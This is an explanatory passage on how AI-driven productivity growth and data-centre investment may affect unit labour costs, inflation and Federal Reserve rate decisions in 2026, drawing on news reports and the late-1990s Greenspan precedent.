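In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5% and productivity by 2.1%, so unit labour costs rose by 2.4%. If productivity had grown by 3.2%, the economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress, the same pay rises would have increased unit labour costs by only 1.3%. With the 2.0% growth they expect if progress is slow, unit labour costs would have risen by 2.5%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is large for a central bank that aims for 2% inflation.

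Many of Warsh's colleagues are more worried about what AI is doing to prices now. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that they blame data centre construction for driving up demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, likewise objects that lower inflation from AI is a long-run bet, while AI is clearly adding to inflation now.

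By late 2026, the practical question for the Fed was whether to raise rates further. Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث* reports that the Fed kept its main rate at 3.75–4% in late October and called inflation still elevated, and that economists expected a rate increase in December. Rugaber writes that several members of the rate-setting committee supported further rate increases after inflation picked up in October.

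The critics have the better case for now, because companies buy the chips and electricity before anyone benefits from the AI that runs on them. Optimism about AI can even justify higher interest rates, because it encourages people to borrow and firms to invest before output has risen. AI could therefore reduce inflation in the 2030s and still leave rates higher than they were before the boom.

The late 1990s offer some support to both sides. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, resisted raising rates because he believed productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed. He was right, and inflation stayed low. But as the boom continued, the Fed raised rates, which reached 6.5% in May 2000.

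Two of Warsh's scenarios would justify lower rates for reasons that have little to do with productivity. If AI replaced many workers, unemployment could rise while GDP grew quickly, and the Fed is responsible for employment as well as prices. If investors lost faith in AI, construction would stop and demand would fall. The Fed could not determine which of these situations it was in from a growth forecast alone, even a correct one.

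The Fed can also wait for better evidence. Its committee normally meets eight times a year and can cut rates within weeks if unit labour costs keep falling, as they did in the third quarter. A government that commits to ten years of spending because it expects growth from AI can't reverse its decision nearly as easily.
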